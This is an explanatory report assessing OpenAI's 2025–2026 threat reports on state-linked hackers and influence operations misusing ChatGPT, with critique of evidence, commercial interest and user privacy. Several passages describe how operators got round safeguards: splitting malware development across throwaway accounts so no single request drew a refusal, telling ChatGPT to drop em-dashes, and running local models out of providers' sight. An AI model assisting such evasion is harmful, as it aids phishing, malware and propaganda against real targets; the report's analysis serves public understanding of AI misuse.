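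Refusals are a limited defense against this method because a request judged on its own will often give no grounds for refusal. Investigators have to connect the requests, and the developer of "ScopeCreep", another case in the June report involving a Russian speaker, tried to prevent that. The developer opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. The finished program was disguised as a popular aiming aid for video games and designed to steal saved passwords and login sessions. OpenAI still linked the accounts but did not explain in detail how. It concluded that the malware had probably reached some real computers but saw no sign of wide distribution.

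Other hackers used ChatGPT mostly for research and routine technical work. The June report describes accounts tied to two Chinese groups that the security industry calls Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Their users looked for public information about US Special Operations Command, satellite communications and government identity cards, and about the companies that supply such technology. They also wanted help guessing passwords and maintaining their own servers. One worked on software to make a fleet of phones post and "like" content on social media, a tool better suited to influence operations than to hacking.

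In the Korean-language cluster in the October report, each account apparently handled a single technical job. The users drafted phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, and often made them look like messages about cryptocurrency from government bodies or financial firms. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign.

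Users in the third October cluster worked in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. They had ChatGPT write short, formal, polite emails from invented academics or conference organizers, then adjusted the tone and regional vocabulary. But they left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also asked how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, though OpenAI could not tell whether they did so. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT had made them faster and improved their language but had given them no new offensive capability.

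This is the hacking case with the best outside evidence. The security firm Volexity was tracking an overlapping group as UTA0388 and in October 2025 published research based on the group's emails. Volexity saw dozens of phishing campaigns over three months, according to a summary in OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* says Volexity had strong evidence that the group used language models. According to Malpedia, an online catalog of malware, Volexity also concluded that the group served the interests of the Chinese state, partly because its developers worked in Simplified Chinese.

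The two companies' findings also match on the malware. Volexity found five versions of a program it calls GOVERSHELL, and the later ones encrypted their communications. OpenAI saw users ask for help encrypting communications in code that partly matched published descriptions of GOVERSHELL. But Volexity's findings don't show that ChatGPT wrote any particular email. The group sent messages in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, while OpenAI reported phishing drafts only in the first three, so some of the writing may have come from other AI models or from accounts that OpenAI never found.

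## How far the evidence supports OpenAI's claims, and what the reports leave out

OpenAI claims that the groups it banned added AI to work they were already doing, gained no new capability from it, and did not win larger audiences with it. The claim about audiences is the oldest of the three and concerns only influence operations. When OpenAI announced its first bans of such operations in May 2024, it reported "no significant audience increase due to our services". Nimmo repeated the point to reporters in June 2025, saying, "For these operations, better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes," according to an NPR story carried by GBH.

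He had explained why a year earlier in another NPR story, carried by Michigan Public (2024). He said AI could help an operation produce more content and translate it better, but it didn't solve the problem of getting that content in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

### Old work with AI added

Most of the 2025 cases fit the claim about existing work. The operators of Nine—emdash Line, for example, asked ChatGPT for niche forums and for lists of common Tibetan names, which other operations have used for fake accounts. OpenAI noted that search engines return similar results, and concluded that AI had made the work more convenient but had not necessarily made the operators more capable. Outside research is consistent with this. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India who create political content or defend against it.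 They identified efficiency gains as a primary concern, which the attention to deceptive deepfakes tends to obscure.

The reports also contain a few exceptions. In June OpenAI described a user tied to Chinese hacking groups who was researching how to automate penetration testing, which means probing a network for weaknesses. A language model would read the results of a network scan, write a command, read the command's output and write the next one. That is a new way of working built around AI, although OpenAI didn't report that the user got it running.

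The Russian operation Stop News went further. Propagandists made news videos long before AI, but its operators used AI to replace much of the production process. They had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, cut the script into two-sentence pieces, and asked ChatGPT for a prompt for each piece, apparently to use with another company's video model. They then had ChatGPT translate the whole script into French. Some of their other videos had an AI-generated newsreader.

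### What counts as a new capability

OpenAI treats a hacking capability as new only if users couldn't have got it from public sources. By that standard, its finding that users gained no new capabilities is plausible, but we can learn little from it about how much a particular user gained. A beginner who gets working code from ChatGPT in an afternoon is better off, even if an expert could have written the same code from public documentation.

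The Chinese-speaking phishing group in the October report discussed in detail how to encrypt its malware's communications, then relied on a simple fixed key. OpenAI described the group's members as technically competent but unsophisticated. It could see what they asked for, but not how far they would have got without help. Anthropic concluded that North Korean workers couldn't do basic coding without Claude, but that was a judgment about particular people, so both companies could be right.

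OpenAI's finding also applies only to its own models as they were in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that the risks will increase as models improve.

### Whether AI won anyone a larger audience

Stop News is among the better evidence for Nimmo's view, because its use of AI became more elaborate while its audience stayed small. In August 2025 its main X account had 172 followers, and no post had received more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that others had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

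Figures like these show that operations using AI had small audiences, but estimating how large the audiences would have been without AI would require comparing the same operation before and after it adopted the technology. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, made such a comparison for DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, they examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site began using AI and found that output doubled while the articles stayed just as persuasive.

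This supports the efficiency claim, but it also shows why efficiency and effectiveness are hard to separate. A site whose existing readers read more of its articles can persuade more people without any single article getting better, but doubling the number of articles will make little difference to a site with no readers. Nimmo's argument about distribution is therefore strongest for new operations with no following, which describes most of those in the 2025 reports.

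Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, was more worried, warning in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was making it exponentially easier for China to create believable, engaging content. The Chinese operations in the 2025 reports don't yet support this. Sponsored Discontent reached the highest category of any of them, but at least some of its articles were probably paid placements.

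A harder test of OpenAI's claims came on 8 October 2026, a year after the last of the three reports, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark". This was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a supposed think tank there under an invented director, "Mia Clark", and its local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

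The rating seems to rest on one episode. By their own account, the operators used a fake email address in May 2026 to pose as an education authority in Lima. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that after a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

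AI's visible contribution to this was small. A person could easily have written the email, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see the operators create campaign material with its models. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unnamed superior, and in some of these they took credit for events they hadn't caused.

The operators made some fakes with AI, though these were a minority of the work. The operation also spread an audio clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports. If AI produced that clip, then AI contributed to some of the operation's impact, but not to the episode in Peru and Poland.

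"Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time, fits Nimmo's argument less well. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen small and medium outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of them. OpenAI placed the articles in Category 4 and the operation's mass-produced social media comments in Category 2. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who worked on the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI had been more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it had helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought they would have found this much harder a few years ago.

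ChatGPT can help with distribution, which Nimmo had treated as the part of the job that AI couldn't do, by writing convincing pitches to editors. But the gain was modest. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, and one of the outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can post without prior review.

### The operations OpenAI doesn't see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from operations that OpenAI detected and chose to write about. The company doesn't estimate how many it misses, and it seldom says how many accounts it banned, using phrases such as "a cluster" or "a small network" instead. Readers therefore can't work out how common any kind of abuse is, or whether it increased between February and October 2025. China's large share of the influence operations may partly reflect where OpenAI's investigators were looking.

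Early bans may also explain the operations' small audiences. OpenAI wrote that Sneer Review was "in its infancy" when the company banned its accounts, and Nimmo said that OpenAI had caught most of the operations in the June report early. An operation that loses its accounts within weeks has little time to find readers. Unhelpful tools would also lead to small audiences, and we can't separate the two effects using the published figures.

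OpenAI is also more likely to catch careless users. Dark Clark's operators wanted to save time on their reports, and Linvill pointed out that this helped get them caught. A more careful group can run a model on its own computers, where no AI company sees the prompts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasizes Chinese models run this way. Users tied to the Chinese hacking groups in the June 2025 report had already asked ChatGPT for help with local installations of models such as DeepSeek.

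When a group moves to another company's commercial model, that company may detect its activity. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI connected it to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI could make that connection only because Anthropic had published the details.

A company's choice of which cases to publish may bias the record in the opposite direction. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. If OpenAI chooses similarly, the abuse it catches but doesn't publish is probably less impressive than the published cases, while the abuse it never catches may be more impressive. Without totals, outsiders can't tell which bias is larger.

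### What bans and outside research change

Several operations carried on without ChatGPT or came back to it after OpenAI banned their accounts. OpenAI first banned the Iranian operation STORM-2035 in August 2024. By June 2025 its operators were again prompting ChatGPT in Persian, usually for about a dozen tweets at a time, on subjects such as Scottish independence and Latino rights in the United States. They now posted only on X, where before they had also used Instagram and websites, and OpenAI thought they were trying harder to keep different parts of their work separate. The Philippine operation High Five tried to return several times. Philstar.com found that part of the Nine—emdash Line network kept posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.

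Publicity may change operators' behavior more than bans do. OpenAI and Meta both wrote about Stop News in 2024, and the French service VIGINUM later found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since then. The timing suggests that exposure made the operators more cautious, though they may have had other reasons. They kept using AI, but shifted to text and to videos made partly with other companies' tools.

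The French investigators could correct OpenAI's original rating of Stop News because the operation's material was on public websites. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the prompts, so the claim about new capabilities depends much more on trust in OpenAI than the audience ratings do.

### Openness, rivals and commercial interest

Few critics have addressed the 2025 reports directly. Most published criticism concerns OpenAI's first report on influence operations, from May 2024, and its June 2026 report on debates about AI.

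Goldstein and DiResta (2024) argued in *Propagandists are using AI too* that AI companies need to be open about how propagandists use their products. Josh Goldstein worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Renée DiResta at the Stanford Internet Observatory. They credited OpenAI for putting its assessment of impact up front, because hype about feeble campaigns can itself damage trust in elections, but they also saw a danger in playing the threat down. Goldstein also warned readers in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* not to "over-index" on the company's report.

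When Dark Reading published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, OpenAI had not yet answered the outlet's question about exactly what it does to stop malicious users. The 2025 reports only partly explain this. OpenAI credited its detection of the ScopeCreep malware only to a "scaled cyber abuse detection process". The June and October reports contain screenshots and tables of techniques, but no list of malicious web addresses or file fingerprints that an independent researcher could check. OpenAI says it shared such indicators with industry partners.

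OpenAI has a good reason not to describe its detection methods in detail, because doing so would help the people it is trying to catch. People online had discussed the em-dash (a long dash) as a sign of AI writing for months, and by October 2025 Cambodian scammers were telling ChatGPT to leave em-dashes out. But this reason doesn't apply to publishing the number of banned accounts or giving vetted researchers samples of the data.

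The choice of cases raises a different concern. In February OpenAI said it was publishing partly to support efforts by "U.S. and allied governments", and its summary began with two Chinese cases. None of the 25 case-study headings from 2025 concerns an operation by a Western government. But OpenAI's cases were not limited to America's rivals. They included the Ghana election network, criminals in several countries, and High Five, which promoted the president of an American ally. In May 2024 OpenAI had also named an Israeli operation. OpenAI blocks access from China, Russia and North Korea, so users there have to disguise their location, which may make its investigators more likely to notice them.

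OpenAI's commercial interest is clearest in the report of June 2026, which covers two small campaigns, both likely from China. The operators of one posed as Americans and complained that AI data centers were raising electricity prices, often linking to real news stories. The operators of the other, "Tech and Tariffs," had apparent ties to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI rated the activity Category 1. An operation with that rating had been one of ten cases in June 2025, but OpenAI gave these two campaigns a report of their own and described data centers as a foundation of American technological leadership.

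Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported the industry's suspicions that China was fueling opposition to data centers, and critics' reply that the industry was using China as a bogeyman. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI was echoing others in the tech industry. TechSpot wrote that a skeptic would expect OpenAI to want to portray the opposition as a Chinese campaign, and that electricity prices near data centers really had risen.

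Nimmo answered that the operators had tried, with no sign of success, to interfere in a debate that "existed already", according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. OpenAI's report does not make the stronger claim that China funds the protests, and the experts in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* were skeptical of it. But politicians were already looking for foreign influence. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate China-linked propagandists over the issue, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted that reports like OpenAI's would add to the story of foreign interference whatever they concluded.

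None of this gives us reason to think that OpenAI invented or exaggerated the campaigns, since it rated their reach as negligible. Its interest is more likely to affect which cases it writes up and how it frames them. The same caution applies to its 2025 claim that its models gave hackers nothing new, because OpenAI sells those models and benefits from that finding.

### Reading users' chats

OpenAI can produce these reports only because it can examine what people type into ChatGPT. It promises to judge patterns of behavior rather than isolated requests, which should protect people who make an innocent request that looks suspicious. But investigators have to read more of someone's chats to establish a pattern, so this safeguard against false accusations also reduces privacy. The reports leave out how many accounts investigators examined and then cleared.

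Users also can't easily tell when a company will pass their chats to the authorities. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, examined 27 public documents from six major American AI companies. None disclosed the specific facts that would trigger a report to the police, or whether it would tell the user afterward. The study covers police referrals in general, not threat reports, but OpenAI has also given authorities information about the scams and fake job applicants it found.

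Companies also face pressure to report more. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and did not notify the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.
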